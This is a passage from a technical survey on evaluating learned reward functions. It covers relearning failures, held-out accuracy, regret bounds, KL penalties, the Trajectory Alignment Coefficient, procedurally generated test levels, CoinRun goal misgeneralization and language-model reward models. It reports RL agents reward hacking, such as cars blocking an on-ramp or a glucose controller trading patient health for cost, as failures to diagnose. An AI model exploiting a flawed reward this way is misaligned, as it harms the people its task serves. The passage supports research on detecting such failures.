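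The comparison slightly favours the generators because they come from the best AIRL runs, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 20. A more serious problem is that the published results give only true returns. Without the returns under the learned rewards, it isn't clear whether the new policies found behaviour that these rewards prefer or failed to learn. The large EPIC distances for both rewards suggest that the rewards are at fault.

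### Relearning failures

McKinney and colleagues studied the same problem in rewards learned from preferences. They use "sampler" for the policy that trains alongside the reward and "relearner" for a new policy trained on the frozen reward. They call it a relearning failure when the sampler does well but the relearner does not.

Their learning procedure repeats four steps. The sampler collects short pieces of trajectory, a labeller compares random pairs of them, the reward network trains on the comparisons, and the sampler trains on the updated reward. The labeller is a program that follows the Bradley–Terry model, which prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

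e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the total true rewards of the two segments. If the totals differ by 1, the program picks the better segment 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it does so 95% of the time.

In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues trained each reward on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each setting, they ran the whole procedure ten times and trained five relearners on every resulting reward. More training gave better samplers but worse relearners, so an evaluator who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the setting that produced the worst rewards.

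McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons are the cause. A sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all its segments have high true reward. The data from the sampler trained for 1 million steps also include poor and mediocre running. A relearner starts with random movements, and a reward network trained almost entirely on good running may give it no useful guidance. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not vary the mix of segments while holding the sampler's training fixed. It also does not settle whether the best policy for the learned reward is bad or just hard to reach from a random start.

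Their gridworld experiment settles that question for a simpler case. A 20 × 20 grid has an inside half and an outside half, joined by a gap two cells wide, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. With only 400 states, McKinney and colleagues could solve for the relearner's policy directly, which rules out failed training. (They solved for a "soft" optimum, which keeps a little randomness in the agent's choices.)

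Across 20 seeds, some relearners trained on a single reward network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so little of the data came from the outside half, and the networks gave some cells there spuriously high rewards. McKinney and colleagues call these values reward delusions. When a delusion exceeds every reward inside, the best policy for the learned reward is to leave the inside half.

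Averaging five networks solved the problem in this environment. Every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. Averaging helps because it shrinks the largest errors. As a rough calculation, if a network's errors on 200 unfamiliar cells were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would be about 2.7 on average. The largest error in the mean of five independent networks would be about 1.2. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some errors, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

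The effect of sampler training did not carry over to every environment. In a 10 × 10 room with a reward in one corner, longer training did not significantly harm the relearners, but the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. This rise wrongly suggested higher regret in that room, though it might have indicated problems in other rooms, which the experiment did not include. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their true rewards were simple, and that what helped in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

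Relearning failures matter when the reward will be used to train another agent, so an evaluation for that use has to train another agent too. They don't matter if the plan is to keep the sampler and discard the reward.

### A wrong reward that trains a good policy

Evaluating a learned reward by training a policy from scratch can still give a false positive. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* shows this in gridworlds where the agent sees an 11 × 11 greyscale image and earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. Michaud, Gleave and Russell fitted a network directly to the true reward on transitions from an expert policy, so the labels contained no human error.

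The true reward depends on whether the agent now covers a cell that held a goal before the move. The network learned a shortcut that depends only on whether any goal block is visible after the move. Its output is about 0 if one is visible and about 1 if none is. The two rules agree in the training environment because the agent hides the only goal by standing on it.

Michaud and colleagues found this with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. They confirmed it with images that could never occur in training. When they deleted the goal, the network output about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. It output a large negative number when they added many goals, even though the agent was standing on one of them.

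They then put a goal in both corners. The learned reward now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Its values were wrong throughout, but reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, which explains the nearly equal returns mentioned earlier. This reward would have passed the rollout method in two environments, including one that was deliberately changed, and would have failed only in a test with some other way to make goals disappear, such as the goal-destroying object described earlier.

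Their Atari experiments show that a policy's return can reveal little about what a reward network has learned. The network for Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, relied mainly on the position of the ball. The network for Seaquest, a submarine game, relied on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point.

| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
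|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

With the score shown, policies trained on the learned reward earned 39% of the true-reward policy's return in Breakout and 41% in Seaquest. The Breakout reward network follows the game, while the Seaquest network reads the score off the screen, but these returns don't show that difference. Hiding the score made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, but the policy trained on it lost only 24% of its return, while the policy trained on the true reward lost 47%. These percentages are only a rough guide because the table has no error bars and returns could vary widely between training runs.

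### Retraining on repaired rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a more encouraging check. It starts from hand-written rewards that lead to bad behaviour in three simulators:

- In Traffic, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the agent's cars block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody else can join.
- In Pandemic, the reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place even when infections are low.
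- In Glucose, the reward puts the cost of treatment first, and the agent sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

The repair method adds to each reward a correction learned from preferences between trajectories from the current policy and trajectories from a reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with three random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal in all three simulators. Training for longer gave the same or better results in Traffic and Pandemic, but not in Glucose.

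Three seeds can miss occasional failures. If one retraining in five failed, all three runs would still succeed about half the time. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 relearners for each setting, which gives a far better chance of catching such failures.

The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the repair procedure used. This is sensible for getting a good policy out of the Glucose reward, but the rollout then shows only that the reward passed at one level of optimisation. Anyone who later uses more computation or a stronger algorithm would need to test the reward again.

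### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Measuring held-out accuracy does not require training a policy. It also avoids failed runs, where either the reward or the training could be at fault. But it weights mistakes by how often they occur in the data, while an agent seeks out whatever receives the highest reward.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three outcomes. The true reward is 1 for a good outcome, 0.5 for a middling one and 0 for a trap. The recorded data contain 49.5% good outcomes, 49.5% middling ones and 1% traps. A test consists of pairs of outcomes drawn at random from the data, excluding pairs of identical outcomes. Pairs of a good and a middling outcome then make up 96.1% of the test, and the two kinds of pair that include a trap make up 1.9% each.

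One candidate orders good and middling correctly but scores the trap highest. Another orders the trap correctly but swaps good and middling.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Agent's choice | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the trap highest | 96.1% | Trap | 1 |
| Swaps good and middling | 3.9% | Middling | 0.5 |

Accuracy ranks the two candidates in the wrong order. The candidate with 96% accuracy leads to the worst possible result, while the one with 4% accuracy does half as much damage. If the three outcomes appeared equally often in the test, the first candidate would score 33% and the second 67%, which is the right order. But an evaluator can balance the test this way only if they know the trap exists and have examples of it.

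Noisy labels make the error even harder to detect. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward itself agrees with only 62.5% of them, because the rewards for different outcomes are close together. The candidate that scores the trap highest agrees with 61.1%, which would not look suspicious on its own.

A rollout would expose this trap immediately, as long as training found it. Held-out accuracy could expose a reward that trains a good policy but is wrong about outcomes the policy never reaches. The two methods miss different errors, so it makes sense to use both.

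### When a low error guarantees low regret

High enough test accuracy does guarantee low regret when the set of outcomes and the data distribution are fixed. In this example, any candidate with accuracy above 96.2% must order good and middling correctly and get at least one of the trap pairs right. It must then rank the good outcome first, so its regret is 0.

A similar guarantee holds for longer tasks if the test measures the size of the reward errors. Let ε be the candidate's average absolute error over the data distribution, and let D_min be the smallest probability that this distribution gives to any transition. Regret splits into three parts:

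regret = [J(π_true) − Ĵ(π_true)] + [Ĵ(π_true) − Ĵ(π_cand)] + [Ĵ(π_cand) − J(π_cand)]

The middle part is never positive, because π_cand is the best policy for the candidate. The outer parts depend only on the candidate's errors. Added up over all transitions, those errors come to at most ε/D_min. Each one counts in proportion to how much more often one policy makes the transition than the other, and this discounted difference is at most 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

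regret ≤ ε / [(1 − γ)D_min]

With 32 states, 4 actions, rewards that depend only on the state and action, uniform data and γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 2,560ε. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 40, so the bound is useful only when the average error is below about 0.016. This is a strict requirement, but the bound can be fairly close to the actual regret. The earlier candidate, with a single wrong reward of 2 in place of −1, has an average error of 0.023, so the bound allows a regret of 60, and the actual regret is 40.

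The guarantee is weak when D_min is small. For any given data distribution, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but no fixed error does so for every distribution. In the three-outcome example, a candidate that scores the trap just above 1 and gets everything else right has an average error barely above the trap's share of the data. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.01% reduces the error to about 0.0001 and raises the accuracy to 99.96%, yet the agent still chooses the trap. If the data contain no traps, D_min is 0 and there is no guarantee. The EPIC bound by Gleave and colleagues also depends on coverage, through the constant K.

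### What regularisation changes

Many training methods discourage the agent from moving too far from a reference policy. A common version subtracts λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty picks outcome x with probability proportional to

reference(x) × e^(R̂(x)/λ)

where R̂ is the candidate reward. A large λ keeps the agent close to the reference policy, and a small one lets it pursue the reward.

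In the three-outcome example, the reference policy chooses each outcome as often as it appears in the data, and the candidate reward assigns 1 to the good outcome, 0.5 to the middling one and 2 to the trap.

| λ | Chance of choosing the trap | True return, trained on candidate | True return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
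| 0.5 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

A strong penalty prevents the disaster but also most of the improvement that a correct reward would bring. It also makes rollouts less informative. At λ = 1, the returns from a disastrous reward and a perfect one differ by only 0.03, so an evaluator could easily approve a reward that fails once someone relaxes the penalty.

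No fixed λ restores a guarantee based on accuracy. If the candidate scores the trap as 10, its accuracy stays at 96.1%, but the agent chooses the trap 99% of the time even at λ = 1. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a regularised agent also responds to their size. The average error would help here, since it rises from 0.02 to 0.1. But the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the trap's rarity. With a trap share of 0.01%, a score of 15 is enough to overcome it, and the average error is then 0.0015.

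The penalty also works poorly if the reference policy is weak. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, agents trained on the faulty rewards with such a penalty did worse than agents trained on the repaired rewards. The authors suggest that the reference policies were too weak for any of the tested penalties to work.

They also prove a result that points to a better choice of test pairs. Suppose the test compares every trajectory that the candidate's optimal policy can produce with every trajectory that the reference policy can produce. The labels are noise-free and mark the trajectory with the lower regret as better, where regret is counted action by action against optimal play. If the candidate agrees with every label, its optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy. This is because the candidate ranks its optimal policy's trajectories at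 least as high as any others, so under perfect agreement the labels must also rank them at least as high as the reference policy's.

In the three-outcome example, this test would compare the trap directly with good and middling outcomes, and the candidate would fail at once. But the evaluator has to train a policy first to know which trajectories to include, so this version of held-out accuracy isn't a low-compute substitute for a rollout. It also guarantees only the reference policy's performance, which may be poor.

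### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a more refined relative of held-out accuracy. Muslimani and colleagues designed it for people who write rewards by hand and have a domain expert's preferences but no true reward. It compares the expert's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return under the candidate reward, using a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

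coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ordering. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The expert can also compare probability distributions over trajectories, which reveals attitudes to risk. In one of the paper's examples, a reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for leaving the car parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for a parked car. An expert would presumably prefer the parked car, even though the expert would rank the three individual outcomes in the same order as the reward does.

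Positive scaling never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change it either when the task runs indefinitely and all the trajectory distributions have the same starting-state distribution. If the expert and the candidate agreed on every possible pair of such distributions, they would rank all policies identically, and worst-case regret would be 0. In practice, the expert labels a finite sample, so coverage is again a problem. With no one-sided ties, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus 1. In the trap example, it is 0.92 for the candidate that leads to the trap and −0.92 for the one that swaps good and middling.

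The main tests so far have measured whether the coefficient helps people. In the original study, 11 practitioners chose between rewards for a small tabular task called Hungry-Thirsty. With access to the coefficient, they were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies, and 82% preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task, which was to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One author acted as the domain expert and labelled 148 pairs of video clips, of which the participants saw 15. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final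 reward, with five seeds, and ran 125 test landings.

The average success rate was 0.63 (standard error 0.18) for participants who saw the coefficient and 0.20 (standard error 0.20) for the five who did not. Muslimani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but it depends heavily on individual results in the smaller group. One nearly perfect reward and four complete failures would produce that group's mean and standard error, and one more success would have cut the gap by about half.

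Neither study's main result shows how closely the coefficient tracks regret, because seeing the number can make people more systematic even if it predicts performance only roughly. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tests the coefficient more directly, in a driving simulator where a program proposes the rewards. The researchers collected 400 preferences and checked how accurately the coefficient, computed before training, predicted which trained agents the evaluator would prefer. It became reliable only above a certain number of preferences. Their main experiments had collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, and they concluded that the coefficient had probably contributed little there.

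Muslimani, Du and colleagues also turn the coefficient into a training objective by replacing the count of correct and incorrect pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a reward minimises this loss exactly when it orders every pair in the data correctly. They call such rewards human-aligned, but the definition covers only the recorded pairs, so a reward that scores the trap highest can still meet it if no pair includes the trap. A reward trained this way will also tend to have a high coefficient on its own training data, so an evaluator needs fresh comparisons, preferably including trajectories from a policy trained on the new reward.

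## Procedurally generated levels and changed environments

Most of the tests so far measured regret in the same environment that supplied the data for the reward or its score. A reward usually has to work in other environments too, and the example with states A, B and C showed that a wrong reward can have zero regret until someone blocks a path. Testing for this requires several different environments that share one true reward.

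Changed environments can come from a level generator, a program that turns a random seed into a level, such as a maze, a map or a stage of a video game. The layout, start state or dynamics change from one level to the next, while the scoring rule stays the same. This differs from the random MDPs, where each environment had its own true rewards.

The true reward and the candidates must both be defined in a way that applies to new maps. A reward of 50 for reaching the destination works on every map, while a table that gives 50 for entering row 3, column 7 gives the wrong reward when the destination is somewhere else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that a reward with a separate value for every transition can't generalise to another task, even if the same kinds of objects earn the same rewards there.

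### The procedure

The validation experiment from the first section then becomes:

1. Write the true reward as a rule that applies to every level.
2. Draw some training levels and learn the candidate rewards on them.
3. Freeze the candidates and score each one with the evaluation method, using only data from the training levels.
4. Draw test levels, either with new seeds or with changed generator settings.
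5. Train new policies on the test levels, for the true reward and for each candidate, and measure regret there.
6. Compare the scores from step 3 with the regrets from step 5.

Levels generated from new seeds test whether a reward still works on more levels of the same kind. Changed settings are a harder test, because the test levels can contain situations that never occurred in training. In both cases, the experimenter should normalise regret within each level before averaging, because otherwise a few levels with large returns will dominate the result.

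### PointMaze with the wall moved

Gleave and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment, with one training maze and one test maze. They computed the distances in the original PointMaze, moved the wall, and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. They needed new policies because a policy trained in the original maze runs into the moved wall.

The distances measured in the original maze still separated the good rewards from the bad ones. Regress and Pref, which were close to the true reward, led to returns of −6.30 and −5.04 in the new maze. The two AIRL rewards and Mirage, which were all far from the true reward under mixed coverage, led to returns between −22.7 and −29.1.

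However, a rollout in the original maze would have predicted these results at least as well. Across the five candidates, the returns of new policies in the original maze have a correlation of 0.99 with the returns in the changed maze. For EPIC distances under mixed coverage, the correlation is −0.86. None of the five candidates works in the original maze but fails in the changed one, so the experiment can't show whether a distance reveals errors that such a rollout misses. A version of Mirage with its trap in a spot that the original wall closes off would make that test possible.

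Random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain Pref's negative regret in this maze. The 95% confidence interval for policies trained on the true reward (−7.14 to −5.82) is entirely below the interval for Pref (−5.22 to −4.88).

### Small diagnostic tasks

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built ten small tasks, each designed to isolate one difficulty in learning from human data.

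| Task | What the agent has to do | Difficulty isolated |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Choose between a slow, safe route and a shortcut that may end in a reward of −100 | Random outcomes |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Continue or end an episode in which every reward is +1 or every reward is −1 | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid while seeing 20 irrelevant random numbers | Irrelevant inputs |
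| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row before getting any reward | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a randomly drawn curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Large inputs |
| InitShift | Find the best reachable end point from a different start than the expert's | Changed start state |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a random goal on a large grid | Unseen starts and goals |
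| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping them | Rules that depend on comparisons |

ProcGoal is the task with a level generator. The agent can start at any of 20,201 positions, and the goal is at one of the 40 positions exactly 10 steps away, so there are about 808,000 possible levels. Training for 500,000 steps, in episodes of 30 steps, covers at most about 2% of them. The true reward depends only on the distance between the agent and the goal, so a learned reward that depends on the agent's absolute position would fail in most levels.

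InitShift shows how a changed start state can expose a wrong reward. The agent chooses left or right twice and reaches one of four end points, with rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert starts at the top and goes right twice to earn +2. The learner starts one step down on the left side, where going left earns +1 and going right earns −1.

An algorithm trained only on the expert's demonstrations might learn a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left. An agent that maximises this reward from the top follows the expert's path, so the regret is 0. From the learner's start, the agent reaches the −1, the worst reachable result, so the normalised regret is 1. Freire and colleagues found that algorithms that used demonstrations to learn a reward for actions did worse than random on this task. An algorithm that learned from preferences succeeded because it could compare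 the paths available from the new start.

The evaluation methods would give conflicting results for this candidate. A rollout from the top would make it look acceptable. With all four paths weighted equally, the true and candidate returns have a correlation of only 0.27, so the ERC distance is 0.60. Held-out accuracy is 60%, because the candidate gets three of the five untied pairs right. Both numbers are clear warnings, but computing them requires data from paths that the expert never takes, because both measures compare returns between paths and the expert's own data contain only one.

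DERAIL tests learning algorithms and includes no such comparison. Freire and colleagues scored the policy that each algorithm produced, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert's, and averaged the scores over 15 seeds. The suite's smaller tasks would also suit tests of evaluation methods, because a computer can solve them exactly and the experimenter knows in advance which error to expect.

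### A hundred delivery gridworlds

Knox and colleagues created a gridworld in which a van drives to a destination. On the map they showed people, reaching the destination gives +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and both end the episode. Each step gives −1 or −2 depending on the road surface, and a coin adds 1 while a roadblock subtracts 1.

They then generated 100 variants. The height was 5, 6 or 10 cells and the width 3, 6, 10 or 15. Up to 30% of the cells ended the episode in failure, and up to 80% carried a smaller penalty. The generator also drew the rewards for success, failure and the smaller penalties from short lists, so the true reward differed from map to map. (The published lists for success and failure appear to be swapped, since every value for success is negative.)

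On each map, they used two methods to learn rewards from computer-generated preferences between three-step segments. The total-reward method assumes that the labeller prefers the segment with more reward. The shortfall method assumes that the labeller prefers the segment closer to optimal play. (Knox and colleagues call this the regret preference model, meaning the regret of a segment, not of a trained policy.) They trained each method on labels generated under its own assumption.

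They used value iteration to find the best policy for each learned reward, then scaled that policy's true return so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. They counted a score above 0.9 as near-optimal. The table gives the number of maps on which each method reached that level.

| Preferences | Both methods | Only shortfall | Only total reward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
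| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A single map could not have shown these differences reliably. With 3,000 preferences, the two methods had the same outcome on 89 of the 100 maps, so a test on one randomly chosen map would probably have shown no difference. On 3 maps, only the total-reward method succeeded, so a test on one of those would have suggested the opposite ranking.

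Testing on many levels also reveals rare failures. If a reward fails on 5% of levels, a test on one level will miss the problem 95% of the time, a test on ten levels will miss it 60% of the time, and a test on 100 levels will almost always catch it. An experimenter could also use many levels to measure how often an evaluation method fails, for example by counting the share of levels on which an approved candidate has a normalised regret above 0.1.

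A share counts a score of 0.89 and a far lower score as the same failure, and it would rise for every method if the generator made easier maps. Small differences can also be due to chance. If the two methods were equally likely to be the only one to succeed on a map, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. Knox and colleagues also compared the returns themselves, which contain more information, and found a significant difference at that data size.

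### One training map and 100 test maps

A second experiment tests whether a learned reward transfers. The 100 gridworlds don't do this, because each reward was learned and tested on the same map. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on a single 10 × 10 map, after teaching them the true reward as amounts of money. This let the researchers use human labels and still calculate the true return of any policy.

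They divided the preferences into 1 to 100 parts, learned a reward from each part, and tested it on the original map and on 100 new maps with the same true reward. On the original map, the shortfall method did significantly better with 5, 10, 20 or 50 parts. On the new maps, they found no significant difference for any number of parts.

This shows that a clear result on one map can become uncertain when the layout varies, and the same could happen to a comparison between evaluation methods. It doesn't prove that the methods transfer equally well, since with 5 or 20 parts the total-reward method still missed the near-optimal level about twice as often on the new maps.

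### Episodes that end early

Many generated levels end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, so episodes have different lengths. Adding a constant to every reward can then change which policy is best, which it wouldn't if all episodes had the same length. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes the reward +1, and the best policy becomes staying away from the goal for as long as possible.

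Held-out accuracy doesn't detect this change if the test segments all have the same length, because both segments in every pair gain the same amount. With noise-free labels, accuracy stays at 100%. The EPIC distance is 0 unless the sampled transitions include the state after the end of an episode, where both rewards are 0.

Knox and colleagues ran into this problem with their human data. Their first 1,437 preferences compared only segments with the same number of steps before the end of the episode. The total-reward method used them to learn a reward that scored −12.7 on the original map, far worse than random behaviour. The method reached near-optimal performance only after they added pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other.

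The two EarlyTerm tasks in DERAIL expose a similar error. Two implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that imitates demonstrations, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. Each was biased towards long or short episodes, and this bias happened to be correct in one of the tasks, so an evaluator who used only that task would have given that implementation a perfect score.

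### A correct reward and a policy that generalises wrongly

High loss on test levels doesn't always mean the reward is wrong. CoinRun, a simple platform game, is the clearest example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether trained agents can handle new levels. The agent starts on the far left, with obstacles between it and a coin on the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The game is now part of Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games.

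In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the true reward, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because running right had always led to the coin in training.

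An agent that ignores the coin still touches it fairly often by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that always moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. Without this baseline, 59% might look like partial success at finding coins.

The reward in these experiments was correct, so its regret is 0 by definition. An evaluator who applied the old policy to the new levels would nevertheless measure a large loss. The loss has two parts:

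loss of the old policy = [J(π_true) − J(π_cand)] + [J(π_cand) − J(π_old)]

Here π_old is the policy from the training levels, π_true is the best policy on the test levels for the true reward, and π_cand is the best policy on those levels for the candidate reward. The first bracket is the regret caused by the reward, and the second is the loss from using π_old instead of a policy optimised for the test levels.

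Retraining on the test levels separates them. For comparison with the true reward, take a candidate that pays for reaching the right-hand end instead of collecting the coin. The two rewards agree on all the training levels, but the policies should differ after retraining:

| Reward | Old policy, coin moved | Retrained policy, coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the coin | Runs right and often misses the coin | Goes to the coin |
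| Reaching the right-hand end | Runs right and often misses the coin | Runs right and avoids the coin if possible |

The second agent has a reason to avoid the coin because touching it stops the episode before the agent reaches the end of the level. Retraining could therefore make its true return even lower.

The published experiments support the first row. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The true reward can evidently teach the right behaviour when the coin is not always at the end of the level. The second row is a prediction, since these experiments did not train agents on a wrong reward.

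Retraining needs the same checks as any other rollout. If a new policy trained on the true reward also fails, the problem is in the training. The experimenter should also retrain on one batch of changed levels and measure returns on another, because a network can memorise the levels it trains on. Gridworld experiments that solve every map with value iteration avoid both problems.

The true reward also has to be unambiguous on the test levels. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on whether the experimenter meant the goal to be defined by colour or by shape, and both fit the training levels.

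### How CoinRun could test evaluation methods

DERAIL, the delivery gridworlds and the CoinRun experiments test learning algorithms or the policies they produce. None of them compares an evaluation method's scores on training levels with regret on test levels. CoinRun would suit this comparison well, because the experimenter can control how often the coin is placed away from the end of the level.

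For example, suppose that half of the recorded runs would reach the right-hand end and the other half die before earning anything. When the coin has moved, half of the surviving runs touch it on the way, which ends the episode, and the other half miss it. An evaluator then compares the true reward with the one for reaching the end:

| Levels with a moved coin | ERC distance | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
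| None | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.10 | 98% |
| All | 0.82 | 0% |

With no moved coins, both methods give the wrong reward a perfect score, as would a rollout. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, the scores still look good, although an agent retrained on this reward could miss nearly every coin once all the coins have moved. Moving the same share of coins during training greatly improved the policies that Langosco and colleagues trained. A learning algorithm can exploit a few informative levels, but those levels barely affect an average over all levels. An evaluator should therefore also report separate scores for levels where likely proxies and the goal reward different behavior.

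## Which assumptions fail for language-model reward models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it to continue existing text and then tune it on human judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response is better, and train a reward model on the answers. The reward model gives a single score r(x, y) to a whole response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

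E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the language model as it was before this last stage. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler penalty from the section on policy training, with β in place of λ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

A reward model is a candidate reward, so the evaluation methods described so far could in principle apply to it. But the experiments that tested those methods relied on conditions that often don't hold for text.

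### Transitions between texts

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and the reward model gives a reward only at the last token.

Adding a token to a text produces exactly one next text, so moving between nearly any two texts in one step is impossible. EPIC draws the next text independently of the current text and token, so it would need rewards for impossible transitions, such as from half a poem to an unrelated document by adding one word.

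The evaluator has to decide what that reward is, because a reward model takes a text as input and not a transition. There are two natural choices, and both make EPIC's canonicalisation nearly useless:

- If the reward depends only on the text that results, every average in EPIC's formula is the same constant, so EPIC just correlates the raw scores.
- If the reward depends on the old text and the added token, the averages run over all possible tokens. Only the token that ends the response earns anything, and with uniform weights it is one token in 50,000, so the scores again hardly change.

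DARD does somewhat better because it uses real next states, but its last term includes transitions from one continuation of a text to an extension of a different continuation. Such a transition is impossible in text unless the two continuations begin with the same token.

Language-model rewards have much less shaping to remove. Without discounting, the shaping terms along a response add up to Φ(finished text) − Φ(prompt), and the first term no longer shrinks towards zero. Shaping is therefore harmless only if all finished responses to a prompt have the same potential. A potential that grew with length, for example, would reward the model for writing more. If the potential of every finished response is zero, the sum is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to the prompt.

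Shaping becomes a problem again when a reward scores individual tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) studies such rewards, which add a second reward to the usual one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model also implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref) for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that, for an optimal policy, this equals the original reward plus V(next text) − V(current text), where V is the best achievable value of the penalised objective from that text onwards. Comparing two such rewards token by token would require canonicalisation. Summing the rewards over each response removes the shaping, except for one constant per prompt.

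STARC's recommended canonicalisation, VAL, gives the same result. If its fixed policy is π_ref, then V(s) is the average score when the reference policy finishes text s. Added up over a response, the VAL values come to

r(x, y) − V(x)

which is the response's score minus the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Skalse and colleagues assume γ below 1, so their theorems don't directly cover this case, but the calculation still works because every response ends.

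All of this applies only while the model writes alone. In a conversation or a web search, part of the next text comes from a user or a website. This makes the transitions random again, so an evaluator also has to deal with S′-redistribution.

### Offsets between prompts

Every policy faces the same prompts, so adding 10 to all scores for one prompt raises every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Preference data don't determine this offset either, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can therefore have different offsets and still lead to the same policy.

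A correlation pooled across prompts changes when a reward model's offset from the true reward differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has two possible responses. One candidate reward model has a different offset on each prompt but otherwise matches the true reward. The other has similar offsets on both prompts but ranks each pair of responses in the wrong order.

| Response | True reward | Different offsets | Reversed |
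|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, good | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Prompt 1, bad | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Prompt 2, good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, bad | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with true reward | – | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Pearson distance | – | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Normalised regret without a penalty | – | 0 | 1 |

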